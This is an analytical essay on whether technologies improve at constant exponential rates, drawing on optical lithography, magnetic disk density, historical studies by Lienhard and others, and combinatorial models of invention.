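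Henderson calls the 240 nm light the i-line, a wavelength that mercury lamps produce, but ASML's *Light and lasers* gives the i-line as 365 nm. (ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines.) At 365 nm, the experts' assumptions would have put the limit even higher, at 2.2 µm. ASML's i-line machines eventually printed features of 0.22 µm, a tenth of that. The wavelength was the same, so lenses and k1 account for the whole difference.

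### Why the successors were late

Companies invested heavily in the successors that experts favoured. At least one company was using electron beams in production by 1977, and IBM alone spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography.

But X-ray machines had to print finer and finer features to compete. Engineers designed the first ones to print features of 1 to 1.5 µm, which would have beaten the optical machines of the late 1970s. By the time Henderson wrote, an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 µm to be worth buying. The masks were a particular problem because an X-ray mask had to be the same size as the pattern on the wafer and was more fragile than an optical one. An optical machine shrinks the image, so its mask can be about five times the size of the pattern.

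Henderson argues that the belief in a natural limit influenced where companies invested. But Nikon and Canon kept improving lenses, so the forecast wasn't self-fulfilling, though such a forecast could be inside a disk-drive firm. A shared belief can stop a technology's progress only if nearly everyone who could improve it acts on that belief.

Henderson's case also has a selection problem, because she chose a technology that had lasted longer than predicted, and her title calls its old age unexpectedly long. Lithography is good evidence that confident predictions of limits can fail, but a case chosen this way can't show how often they do. Henderson also wrote that progress in lithography had become increasingly expensive, as Foster would have expected, and that a plot of feature size against research effort looked strikingly like his curve.

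### From 1.44 micrometres to 8 nanometres

The next prediction also failed. By 1994, experts put the optical limit at about 0.20 µm, so at the industry's pace, optical lithography would need replacing within three or four years. Chipmakers instead moved to deep ultraviolet light, first at 248 nm and then at 193 nm. Putting water between the lens and the wafer raised the aperture by another 45%, according to *High-NA EUVL* from imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology. The best of these machines got down to a little over 30 nm, about a sixth of the 1994 limit.

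Chipmakers went further by printing a single layer in several passes. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es explain in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* that the features had become much smaller than the light's 193 nm wavelength, so a finished pattern needed several masks. Chips kept improving even though individual exposures had almost stopped improving, but each layer took more work.

Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, finally took over as the successor. In *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*, Middleton (2024) reports that EUV cut the smallest feature to 13 nm and that ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV machines in 2010. EUV machines focus light with mirrors again. Their numerical aperture was 0.33 at first and is 0.55 in the newest generation, called High NA. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* gives the resolution of the current High NA machine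 as 8 nm.

The table puts these stages into the formula. The k1 values in the last two rows follow from the other figures.

| Stage | k1 | Wavelength | Aperture | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 1 | 436 nm | 0.167 | 2.6 µm |
| Predicted limit | 1 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.44 µm |
| The same light with larger lenses | 1 | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.48 µm |
| Larger lenses and a lower k1 | 0.5 | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.24 µm |
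| First EUV generation | 0.32 | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm |
| High NA EUV | 0.33 | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm |

From the first row to the last, resolution improved about 325-fold. The shorter wavelength contributed a factor of 32, the larger aperture 3.3 and the lower k1 3.1. Because these factors multiply, their percentage rates of improvement add. When one stalls, overall progress slows but doesn't stop, and faster progress in the others can make up for it. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* attributes the industry's progress between changes of wavelength to improvements in lenses and k1.

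The overall rate is about 13% a year over some 45 years. A presentation by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues shows a hundredfold improvement in 35 years, which is also 13% a year. But both rates are averages calculated from the start and end points, and the steps in between were very uneven. The first three changes of light source shortened the wavelength by 16%, 32% and 22%, and the change to EUV shortened it by 93%.

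A larger aperture still reduces the depth of focus. Henderson's formula gives a depth of focus of about 22 nm for a High NA machine, compared with 7,800 nm for a machine of the late 1970s. In *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*, imec expects the depth of focus to be two to three times smaller than in the first EUV generation, which is one reason for using thinner layers of resist. Chipmakers again have to improve their own processes to benefit from a larger aperture.

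Chipmakers also have to decide whether a new machine is worth the price. In the late 1960s, a lithography machine cost a few thousand dollars. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* puts a High NA machine at $400 million, about twice the price of a standard EUV machine. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel already uses High NA for some layers of a processor it makes in high volume. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start production with it in 2028, and TSMC, which had questioned the price, plans to follow in 2030. So even after a successor works, several years can pass before most of the field adopts it.

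### Is a steady rate true by definition?

A critic of Magee's group may say that if every successor counts as the same technology, no technology ever slows down, so the claim of a constant rate is true by definition.

A broad definition makes continued progress more likely but doesn't make its rate constant, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose an old technology improves by 5% a year and a new one by 30%, and the new one takes the lead after 20 years. Each improves at a constant rate, but if they are counted as one technology, the rate jumps from 5% to 30%. Combining incandescent lamps with LEDs would probably produce such a jump, so a broader definition can make the group's claim false.

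Broad trends can also slow down. Improvement in passenger aircraft slowed on the group's own metric, even though its definition allowed for new engines, wings and materials. The Roots of Progress describes a much broader trend, J. Storrs Hall's curve of energy use per person, which covered every source of energy. It rose exponentially for a couple of centuries, then flattened around 1970. This case shows that even the broadest possible definition doesn't guarantee a steady trend, although energy use is not a measure of performance.

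The critic is right about definitions that researchers adjust after seeing the results. Someone who counts a successor as the same technology when it continues the trend, and as a different one when it doesn't, will always find a constant rate of improvement. To prevent this, researchers have to decide what counts as the same technology before they know how the successor performs, and apply the same rule to successors that failed.

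A thin-film disk-drive head clearly belongs in the record of magnetic storage, because it does the same job as earlier heads in the same kind of drive, and the same metric applies to both. A memory chip that replaces the whole drive stores data by a different principle, and Magee's group puts it in a separate domain.

EUV is harder to classify. It uses masks and resists and obeys the same formula as older lithography, so it arguably draws on the same body of knowledge. But ASML's *Making EUV* says that researchers first called it soft X-ray lithography, and Henderson's study distinguishes X-ray machines from optical machines, which use visible light. If EUV counts as X-ray lithography, then optical lithography levelled off at a little over 30 nm, and one could say that the experts of the 1970s named roughly the right successor but were wrong about the date by some decades. Defined more broadly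 as projecting a mask's image onto a wafer, the technology has kept improving, down to 8 nm.

Both descriptions are accurate, and which is more useful depends on the decision. A company planning chips for 2035 should use the broad one, because it cares how small the features will be, whatever light prints them. The narrow one is more useful to a manufacturer of lenses for deep ultraviolet machines, because progress in extreme ultraviolet may take away its customers.

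### Successors that nobody has invented yet

Forecasters who consider only existing designs often predict a slowdown too early, as the lithography experts did in the 1970s and again in 1994. But assuming that better designs will always replace them would have led to large errors about aircraft.

One way to predict limits better is to separate those set by physics from those set by current practice. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical minimum for k1, and the aperture of a lens can't exceed 1 in air or a vacuum. In the late 1970s, k1 was four times its minimum and the aperture was a sixth of its maximum, so engineers could in principle have improved resolution 24-fold without changing the wavelength of the light. The predicted limit of 1.44 µm allowed for almost none of this improvement.

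By the same calculation, a High NA machine's resolution can improve by a factor of only about 2.4, from 8 nm to 3.4 nm. At 13% a year, the industry would reach that limit in less than seven years. The prediction that lithography will slow down without a shorter wavelength of light is therefore better founded today than in 1977. It could still be wrong, because chipmakers can print a layer in several passes, as they did at 193 nm, and resolution formulas don't account for that.

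Forecasters can also look at what is already in the laboratory. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, about 25 years before the first pre-production machines. A successor that will matter in ten years often already exists, so forecasters should worry about a field with no candidates. A promising candidate may still fail to become the successor, as X-ray and electron-beam machines did.

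A new technology's performance only partly determines how soon it replaces the old one. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, compared ten technology transitions in lithography equipment. In their framework, replacement should be slowest when the new technology lacks other things it needs, such as masks and resists, while improvements in those surrounding technologies can still make the old one much better. X-ray lithography was in this position in the 1980s.

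When no candidate for a successor exists yet, the main evidence about whether one will arrive on time is how often earlier successors did. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of another success, after s successes in n attempts, as (s + 1) / (n + 2). Lithography has moved to a shorter wavelength of light four times, from 436 nm to 365, 248, 193 and then 13.5 nm (EUV). If all four changes came on time, the chance that the next one will too is 5/6, or 83%. If EUV was late, as the years of repeated passes at 193 nm suggest, that chance is 4/6, or 67%, and the chance that the next two both arrive on time is just under half.

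These figures are probably too optimistic for an average technology. People study lithography because new methods kept arriving to replace the old ones. The rule also treats every change as equally difficult, although EUV was clearly harder than the others. The same caution applies to AI, where new methods have repeatedly replaced old ones.

A forecaster can still turn such odds into a forecast. If a field improves by 13% a year when the next successor is on time and by 4% when it is late, two-to-one odds that it will be on time give an average of 10%. That is below the historical rate, although the field has not slowed down yet. The estimate would rise if the forecaster also allowed for a successor that arrives early or, like EUV, brings a much larger improvement than earlier ones.

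## Do older technologies improve more slowly, and is age the reason?

Older technologies tend to improve more slowly than newer ones, though the pattern is weaker than it first looks. There is little evidence that age itself is the reason. Some technologies have started improving faster after decades of slower progress, and one of the best-documented slowdowns, in magnetic disks, came as the disks approached a physical limit.

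### Old and new technologies compared

Sood and colleagues, whose Step And Wait model did well in the five-year forecasting contest, also fitted an exponential curve to each of their 25 technologies' records. Incandescent light, which dates from 1879, improved by about 2% a year, LEDs (1965) by 13% and wireless data transfer (1982) by 60%. In their main model, newer technologies improve in larger steps with shorter waits between them, after allowing for the number of competitors and the order of entry into the market. Wireless, for example, improves in sixfold steps about 2.7 years apart.

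The pattern is much less clear among technologies that do the same job. The table lists k from the exponential fits and each technology's year of introduction.

| Market | Oldest technology | Newest technology | Fastest technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Incandescent (1879), 2% | Microwave discharge (1989), 1% | LED (1965), 13% |
| Data storage | Magnetic (1937), 31% | Holographic (2002), 12%; semiconductor (2002), 26% | Magnetic (1937), 31% |
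| Monitors | Cathode-ray tube (1929), 19% | Liquid crystal on silicon (2004), 2% | Liquid crystal (1967), 21% |
| Printers | Dot matrix (1953), 7% | Thermal (1979), 29% | Inkjet (1975), 32% |
| Data transfer | Copper and aluminium wire (1962), 38% | Wireless (1982), 60% | Wireless (1982), 60% |
| Car batteries | Galvanic cell (1780), 6% | Flow cell (1980), 2% | Fuel cell (1838), 10% |

In four of the six markets, the newest technology improves more slowly than the oldest. Across all 25 technologies, the correlation between the year of introduction and the logarithm of k is only about 0.2. Some of the newest technologies have only a few years of data, so their rates are unreliable, but the table shows no sign of a strong general rule.

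Much of the contrast between incandescent light and wireless comes from their markets, lighting and data transfer. All three data-transfer technologies date from 1962 or later and improve by at least 38% a year. Three of the five lighting technologies date from before 1940 and improve by 3% a year or less. Lighting is also measured in lumens per watt, which has a physical maximum, while megabits per second has no built-in maximum.

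### Age, vintage and calendar time

Even a strong link between k and the year of introduction could reflect vintage rather than age. Age equals the current year minus vintage, so a comparison made in a single year can't separate the two.

Suppose researchers measure three technologies in 2000 and find improvement rates of 10%, 15% and 19%. Every technology might start at 20% and lose a tenth of a percentage point a year, or each might keep its starting rate, with later technologies starting faster. Both explanations fit the data from 2000, but they predict different rates for 2020.

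| Year introduced | k in 2000 | k in 2020 if rates fall with age | k in 2020 if rates stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 1950 | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| 1990 | 19% | 17% | 19% |

Following the same technologies for another 20 years therefore helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Research tools could improve over those 20 years and add a tenth of a percentage point a year to every technology's rate. That would exactly cancel the effect of ageing, and the rates in 2020 would still be 10%, 15% and 19%. A forecaster couldn't detect the cancellation from data on rates alone, but would want to know about it because the rates would start to fall if tools stopped improving.

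Sood and colleagues give two kinds of reasons for expecting newer technologies to improve faster. Some are about the modern research environment, which has more spending, more researchers, better laboratories and tools, faster communication of results and more countries taking part. Others are about ageing, and include the explanations of Foster, Sahal and Fleming. Either kind could explain what Sood and colleagues found.

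The explanations based on the research environment are also incomplete. Better tools should help old technologies too, since an engineer working on incandescent lamps in 2000 had far better instruments than one in 1880. Those tools would give new technologies an advantage only if something stopped old ones from benefiting as much, such as a nearby limit or a shortage of interested engineers.

The comparison is also uneven because each k covers a different period. The rate for incandescent light includes the decades before electronic computers and modern materials science, while the rate for wireless only covers years from 1982 on. Comparing both over 1982–2009 would be fairer. Magee's group partly does this by using data from after 1976 where it can.

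Sood and colleagues also suggest that a technology can appear to mature for a reason that has little to do with age or tools: a newcomer has changed what its makers are trying to improve. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on screen resolution until compact liquid-crystal monitors arrived. Customers then began to want compactness, so cathode-ray makers had to work on that too, and resolution improved more slowly.

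Nuclear and solar power are nearly the same age. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical use of solar cells came in 1958. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13% a year over 20 years, while the cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year. A two-year difference in vintage, and therefore in age, can't explain such different cost trends.

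### Lienhard's fixed rates

If a technology keeps the rate it started with, old technologies will be slow because of when they began. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, argued for this view using 14 examples, from the mechanical clock to the integrated circuit. He measured progress by n, the factor by which a technology improves in 30 years, which he took to be an engineer's productive working life. In terms of the improvement rate,

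k = ln n / 30

The accuracy of mechanical clocks roughly doubled every 30 years between 1400 and 1920, so k was about 2.2%. The efficiency of steam engines grew 2.5-fold per working life, or 3.1% a year. Lienhard found that technologies begun before the 1830s all improved at about this pace, and that after that, the later a technology began, the faster it improved at first. Per working life, refrigeration to very low temperatures, which he dated from 1860, improved 21-fold, the height reached by liquid-fuelled rockets, from 1926, grew 807-fold, and computers, from 1945, improved a trillion-fold, which is a k of 92%.

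Lienhard says that a technology's rate of improvement, "once established, does not change". His best example is the speed of travel on land, which rose from 17 miles per hour in a steam car of 1803 to 614 in a car of 1965. It grew by about 2% a year throughout, even though engineering changed enormously after the 1830s. This is evidence against the idea that better tools speed up every technology, and also against the idea that ageing slows improvement, since land transport was still improving at its usual rate after more than 160 years.

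He suggests that engineers and the public get used to a certain pace of improvement in each technology and neither demand nor accept a faster one. He gives no direct evidence for this guess about their motives, and he acknowledges that historians would need to study engineers' letters and other writings to find out how the process worked.

Lienhard's rule also stops applying once a technology is "complete", which he defines as the point when further inventions can no longer improve it indefinitely. The efficiency of steam power fell below its earlier trend after about 1850. On that trend, the best plants would have reached about 76% by 1902, but he gives 27% for that year. Foster would have called this maturity. Lienhard attributes it to the limits of materials and thermodynamics, and counts steam as an example of a constant rate up to 1850.

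The constant rates are also long-run averages, which can include pauses lasting generations. Balloonists reached 9,000 feet in 1783 but could go little higher until the twentieth century, when fliers got breathing equipment. Lienhard still treats human altitude records from 1792 to 1961 as one trend with one rate. His table of clocks lists nothing more accurate than the best 1758 clock until 1877.

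The trend in starting rates fits later technologies poorly. Lienhard's formula implies that a technology begun in 1965 should improve by about 100% a year, and later ones by even more. Sood and colleagues list 16 technologies introduced in 1965 or later, and the fastest, wireless, improves by 60% a year. LEDs improve by 13% and flow batteries by 2%. The fastest examples in Lienhard's sample were radio, particle accelerators, computers and integrated circuits, so his trend probably reflected the rise of electronics more than a general tendency for newer technologies to improve faster.

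### Disk density since 1990

Magnetic disks have one of the longest and most detailed records of any modern technology. The first disk drive, which IBM introduced in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* reports that storage density grew 50% a year until 1971 and about 25% a year for the next two decades, "as the underlying technologies matured". Christensen's estimate for 1970 to 1989 was higher, at 34% a year. An analyst in 1990 could reasonably have concluded that disks were on the upper part of an S-curve.

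Instead, the growth rate for hard disks more than doubled. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, show annual growth rising to 60% after magneto-resistive heads arrived in the early 1990s, and to about 100% with an improved version, the giant magneto-resistive head. Disks improved fastest when the technology was more than 40 years old.

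| Period | Years since the first disk drive | Yearly growth in density |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 0–15 | 50% |
| 1971–1991 | 15–35 | About 25% |
| 1991 to late 1990s | 35 to about 41 | 60% |
| Late 1990s to 2003 | About 41–47 | About 100% |
| 2003–2011 | 47–55 | 34% |
| 2011–2021 | 55–65 | 4% |

The last two rows follow from densities at three dates. Grochowski and Halem report a 35-million-fold increase since 1956, which works out to 70 gigabits per square inch. eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density* gives 744 gigabits for 2011. By 2021, density had been around 1,100 gigabits for several years, according to Tom's Hardware.

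Estimates of the slowdown vary with the drives and years included. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn) puts growth at 14% a year over eight years up to the mid-2010s, and slowing. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*, a 2025 post on DSHR's Blog, gives a more recent IBM figure of 8%. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, March 2026) still describes disk density as growing more slowly than it used to. Both rates are far below the 60% to 100% of the 1990s.

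Grochowski and Halem predicted in 2003 that growth would have to slow from 100% because heads and disks were becoming harder to make. Later forecasters were less cautious. The report that eWeek covered in 2012 forecast 1,800 gigabits per square inch by 2016, but disks still had not reached that density in 2021. An industry roadmap described in AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by '25* (2014) projected growth of 30% a year, which would lead to 10,000 gigabits per square inch and 100-terabyte drives by 2025. *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) reports that the first generation of Seagate's newest drives holds 30 to 36 terabytes.

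### Was it age or a limit?

A disk stores each bit in tiny magnetic grains. Smaller grains allow higher density, but if the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* describes how engineers postponed this problem, partly by magnetising the grains perpendicular to the disk's surface. Products then stored about 300 gigabits per square inch, and it warned that growth of 30% to 40% a year would soon bring them to a new limit near 1,000 gigabits per square inch.

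Density then stalled at about 1,100. The predicted limit was roughly right for about a decade, although earlier predictions of limits had often failed for disks, as they had for lithography. The timing and level of the plateau both suggest that approaching a limit caused much of the slowdown.

Magnetic tape makes age an even less convincing explanation. Tape is older than disk, but DSHR's Blog reports that tape's density is growing by 27% a year, more than three times as fast as disk's. Fontana and colleagues likewise found it growing by 25% a year with no sign of slowing. Tape is therefore an exception to the blog post's generalization that technologies tend to improve faster at first and more slowly as they age. Tape still stores data far less densely than disk, so it has more room to improve before its grains become unstable.

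Tape also benefits from work that disk engineers have already done. Laboratories demonstrated the density of today's tape in 2006, and it reached products in 2022. Tape makers can therefore predict their next few products with some confidence, whereas disk makers had to introduce a new way of writing data. A technology that lags behind a similar one may improve at a steady rate for longer because its engineers can reuse existing solutions.

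Reduced research spending may also have contributed to the slowdown. Disk's share of the storage market declined dramatically from 2008 until the trend reversed in 2024, according to a 2026 post on DSHR's Blog. A shrinking share gives firms less reason to pay for difficult research. But slower progress also makes disks less competitive with flash memory, so the slowdown could have caused some of the decline in share. Without figures for research spending, we can't tell how much each effect mattered.

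The capacity available to customers slowed much less than density did. The largest drives doubled from 10 to 20 terabytes between 2016 and 2021, or 15% a year, while density barely grew. Standard drives have fixed outside dimensions, so most of the gain must have come from fitting more disk surface inside. That method is also limited, because only so many disks fit in the case.

Disks may now be improving faster again. Heat-assisted magnetic recording uses a laser to warm a spot on the disk so that the head can write on a material whose grains stay stable when cool. Drives that use it hold up to 44 terabytes and are in production for two large cloud providers, according to Tech Edition's *Seagate pushes HAMR hard drives toward the next phase of AI-scale storage*. Capacity grew from 20 to 44 terabytes in about five years, or 17% a year, but density grew more slowly if some of the gain came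 from extra disks in each drive.

Longer-term progress depends on how quickly laboratory results reach customers. A chart by Trantham (2026) shows demonstrations of up to 7 terabytes on a single disk, and El Batal and Prohofsky's timeline goes beyond 10 terabytes per disk. But Seagate took 23 years to deploy heat-assisted recording after first demonstrating it. If density grows by 15% or 20% a year over the next decade, the 2010s will look like a pause between two recording methods. If growth falls back to a few percent, Foster's account of a maturing technology will fit disks better than it does now.

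### Other changes of speed

Coal-fired power plants are another technology whose progress stopped. Farmer and Lafond describe work by McNerney and colleagues, who found that the cost of building these plants fell for decades but began to rise around 1980. Part of the rise may have come from the need to produce cleaner and safer electricity, which costs more, rather than from the technology's age. In a simple cost series, that extra spending looks like lost progress, even if the public gets cleaner air in return.

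Coal power also has a limit that has nothing to do with the age of its design. Fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost, and the price of coal has not trended downward in 150 years. Farmer and Lafond point out that typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even an unrealistically large improvement in efficiency could only halve the fuel needed. As with wind power, the part of the cost that doesn't fall eventually slows the decline of the total.

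Computers, by contrast, have improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, according to a 2007 study by the economist William Nordhaus that Farmer and Lafond cite. Progress sped up around the middle of the twentieth century, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators and people working by hand. Farmer and Lafond therefore suggest that a constant rate of improvement may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less.

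Whether computing counts as an old technology that sped up depends on how a technology is defined. If it is defined by its function, computing does count, because calculation was already very old when the electronic computer arrived and then began to improve much faster. Under Magee's definition, electronic and mechanical machines belong to separate domains, and the newer domain has a higher rate of improvement. Lienhard would also have treated the electronic computer as a replacement. Calculation began to improve faster because a newer technology took over the function.

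Disks are a clearer example of an old technology speeding up, because drives with old and new read heads belong to the same domain. The new heads raised the growth rate from about 25% to 100%, which is evidence against the view that a technology's rate of improvement is fixed from the start.

### Which technologies get into the data

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Those 13 include nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and American corn. Leaving them out makes technologies appear to improve faster on average than they do. It can also hide technologies that once improved and then stopped.

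Suppose a product's cost falls by 5% a year for ten years and then stays flat for twenty, with random yearly shocks of about 10%. If the record ends after the tenth year, the product would typically pass Farmer and Lafond's test and enter the sample as a steady improver. The full 30-year record includes the slowdown, but the average fall over that period is only 1.7% a year, too small to distinguish from the noise, so the test would exclude the product.

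The bias is probably modest in their sample. Even if all 13 excluded technologies had slowed with age, they would be only a fifth of the total. Several are also commodities whose prices depend heavily on raw materials, land or weather, so their flat costs are weak evidence about ageing. The cost of corn, for instance, fell by about 2% a year over 34 years, about as fast as milk's, but its yearly shocks were about 17%, compared with 2% for milk. The test dropped corn and kept milk mainly because of this difference in noise.

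The dates when records end matter more. Many of Farmer and Lafond's chemical records stop in the early 1970s because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The group could not have known which chemicals would stall later, so the cutoff doesn't favour successful ones, but it does remove the years in which a slowdown would have been most likely to appear.

Data records can also end because progress has slowed. Tom's Hardware reports that disk makers used to boast about new highs in density but no longer highlight density in their specifications. A researcher relying on those specifications would have plenty of data from the fast years and little from the slow ones. Farmer and Lafond's disk-drive record covers 20 years, in which cost fell by about 44% a year. That is within the range of price declines, 37% to 50%, that Grochowski and Halem associate with density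 growth of 60% to 100%, so the record probably comes mostly from the fast years.

Missing data at the start of a record can hide an acceleration. People often begin to publish figures for a technology once it looks promising, when it may already be improving quickly. If the slow early years are missing, a technology that sped up will seem to have improved at a constant rate, or even to have slowed down from the beginning. This would make both Foster's early flat stretch and any later rise in k harder to find.

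Keeping only record-setting data points, as Magee's group does, can hide stagnation in the middle of a series as well as at its end. In Lienhard's clock table, the Greenwich Observatory's clock of 1850 was less accurate than the best clock of 1758. A list of records would omit the 1850 clock and go straight from 1758 to 1877, and a line between those two points would look like slow but steady progress.

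Most of these biases make a constant rate look more common than it is, although collections of famous failures, such as Foster's, make it look less common. A fairer test would start with a list of technologies compiled long ago and follow all of them to the present, including those that stalled or disappeared. The Boston Consulting Group's chemicals would be a good choice, because the book came out more than 50 years ago and nobody chose its chemicals based on what happened to them afterwards.

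## What keeps a rate constant, and what would make it fall?

A technology can improve at a constant yearly rate even if each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the amount of work keeps growing. The rate falls if that growth stops, if inventors run out of ideas to combine, or if further changes to a design bring smaller gains. Researchers have useful models of these causes but much weaker evidence about which matters most.

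### Ideas that combine into more ideas

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee try to explain why performance grows exponentially and why the rate differs so much between domains. Their model starts with a pool of operating ideas, which are ways of using a natural effect for some purpose. Inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, often from unrelated fields. The Wright brothers, for example, compared flying with riding a bicycle, which the rider has to control constantly. They also watched how birds adjust their wing tips, and warped their aircraft's wings to act like the vanes of a windmill.

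In the model, each idea gets about one chance a year to combine with another, so a pool of 1,000 ideas allows 500 attempts. If a quarter of them succeed, the pool gains 125 ideas, or 12.5%. The next year it allows about 560 attempts, which add about 140 ideas, or 12.5% again. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the pool grows at a rate of

K = ln(1 + P/2)

With P at 0.25, K is 11.8% a year. (It has nothing to do with the K that stood for yearly shocks in Farmer and Lafond's forecasts.)

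### Why chips improve faster than engines

Every domain draws on the same pool of ideas, so the pool can't explain why some improve faster than others. Basnet and Magee attribute the differences to how strongly a product's parts interact and how its performance changes with size.

Interactions slow progress because changing one part of a machine affects others, and engineers keep a change only if it improves the whole machine. Let d be the number of parts that a change to one part affects, including that part itself. In the model, the number of ideas a domain can use grows as the size of the pool raised to the power 1/d. When the pool doubles, a domain with d = 1 can use twice as many ideas, but a domain with d = 3 can use only 26% more.

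Basnet and Magee rely here on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argues that machines that carry power can't separate their parts as cleanly as chips can. The parts that send and receive power have to match each other, many parts do several jobs to save space, and side effects such as waste heat take a lot of work to control. This agrees with the rates Magee's group measured, since no energy domain improves by as much as 15% a year.

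Size matters because some products gain more than others from the same change in dimensions. If engineers halve the size of a chip's features, the chip can do about eight times as many calculations per second in the same volume. If they double every dimension of a blast furnace, its output grows eightfold with its volume and its cost fourfold with its surface area, so output per dollar only doubles. Let A be the power that links performance to size, which is 3 for the chip (ignoring its sign) and 1 for the furnace. The formula in the paper is

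K_J = (±1) · A_J · K / d_J

where K_J is the improvement rate k of domain J. The ±1 makes the rate positive for products that improve by getting smaller, whose A is negative. With K at 11.8%, a domain with A = 3 and d = 1 improves by 35% a year, and a domain with A = 1 and d = 4 improves by 3%.

Those two results are close to the measured rates for microprocessors and electric motors, but a modeller could get almost any rate by choosing different inputs. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that K is known only approximately. They compare scaling in just two domains, chips and combustion engines, and say a rigorous test would need at least ten. Chips improve about seven times as fast as engines. Scaling explains a factor of at least three, which leaves a factor of about two for interactions. They also report a separate test with patent data that supports the role of interactions.

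### What would end the exponential

The formula gives a constant rate only if K, A and d all stay constant. K falls if inventors run out of combinations. Basnet and Magee first let inventors reuse the same ideas without limit, which they consider unrealistic. They then allow each new idea to use any basic idea only once, where a basic idea is one that first puts a natural effect to use. With n basic ideas, the pool can never exceed

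2^n − 1

Ten basic ideas allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. The pool of ideas grows exponentially at first and then levels off in an S-curve. Growing at 11.8% a year, a pool that starts with ten basic ideas would reach its limit in about 39 years, and one that starts with twenty in about 92.

New science can raise the limit by supplying more basic ideas. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the limit, and the pool doubles in just under six years, so growth can continue if a new basic idea arrives at least that often. In the simulations, a basic idea arrives whenever scientific understanding has grown by a set factor since the last one arrived. Science also depends on technology, because researchers need instruments to test their theories. The table shows five of the nine settings that Basnet and Magee tried.

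| Basic ideas at the start | Growth in science needed for a new one | Growth of the pool per year | r² of an exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5-fold | 12.3% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 3-fold | 5.5% | 0.959 |
| 5 | 5-fold | 3.9% | 0.943 |
| 10 | 5-fold | 11.7% | 0.983 |
| 20 | 5-fold | 11.9% | 0.998 |

The pools in the second and third rows stalled repeatedly until science added something new. The pool in the fourth row grew smoothly for a long time and then began to stall too. Yet an exponential fits all of them with an r² above 0.94, so a real technology could stall several times and still pass the test that Magee's group used.

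In this model, all domains share one pool of ideas, so running out of ideas would slow them all by the same proportion. That can't explain why passenger aircraft stopped getting bigger and faster while chips kept improving. One domain can slow down by itself only if its own A or d changes.

Basnet and Magee treat A as constant, but one of their examples shows how it can fall. An engine produces power in proportion to its volume and loses heat in proportion to its surface area, so its power per unit of volume is a − b/s, where s is its size and a and b are constants. If a is 10 and b is 5, doubling the size from 1 to 2 raises power per unit of volume by 50%, from 5 to 7.5. The next two doublings raise it by 17% and 7%. Even if inventors had as many ideas as ever, the engine would improve more and more slowly, as Foster predicted for a design near its limit.

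Basnet and Magee also assume that people make more attempts to combine ideas as the pool of ideas grows. They call this assumption critical, and support it with the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and the number of engineers. If inventors started with 1,000 ideas and made 500 attempts every year, they would add 125 ideas a year. After eight years the pool would contain 2,000 ideas, so the annual gain would have halved from 12.5% to 6.25%, even though plenty of ideas were left to combine.

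### Complex designs and bottlenecks

The 1/d in Basnet and Magee's formula comes from an earlier model of how trial and error reduces costs. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) treats a product or process as made of many components, each with its own cost. A component might be moving a box across a room, which a factory could do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt.

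At each attempt, the model picks a component at random and redraws its cost and the cost of every component it affects. It keeps the new costs only if their total is lower. For a single component whose new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of an improvement equals the current cost. Half of all attempts succeed at a cost of 0.5, but only one in a hundred does at 0.01. Each success cuts the cost by half on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls.

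With more components, cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −α, where

α = 1 / (γd)

and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. If γ is 1 and each component affects only itself, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. If each component affects three, including itself, it takes eight times as many. Doubling the attempts then cuts the cost by about 20%, which McNerney and colleagues say is a common figure in real industries.

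This model produces a constant yearly rate only if the number of attempts grows. If engineers make the same number of attempts every year, the improvement rate after t years is α/t. With α at one third, the rate is 3.3% after ten years and 1.7% after twenty. Basnet and Magee get an exponential from the same mechanism because their number of attempts grows by a fixed percentage each year. In both models, a constant rate requires growing effort, even when a simpler design makes that effort more productive.

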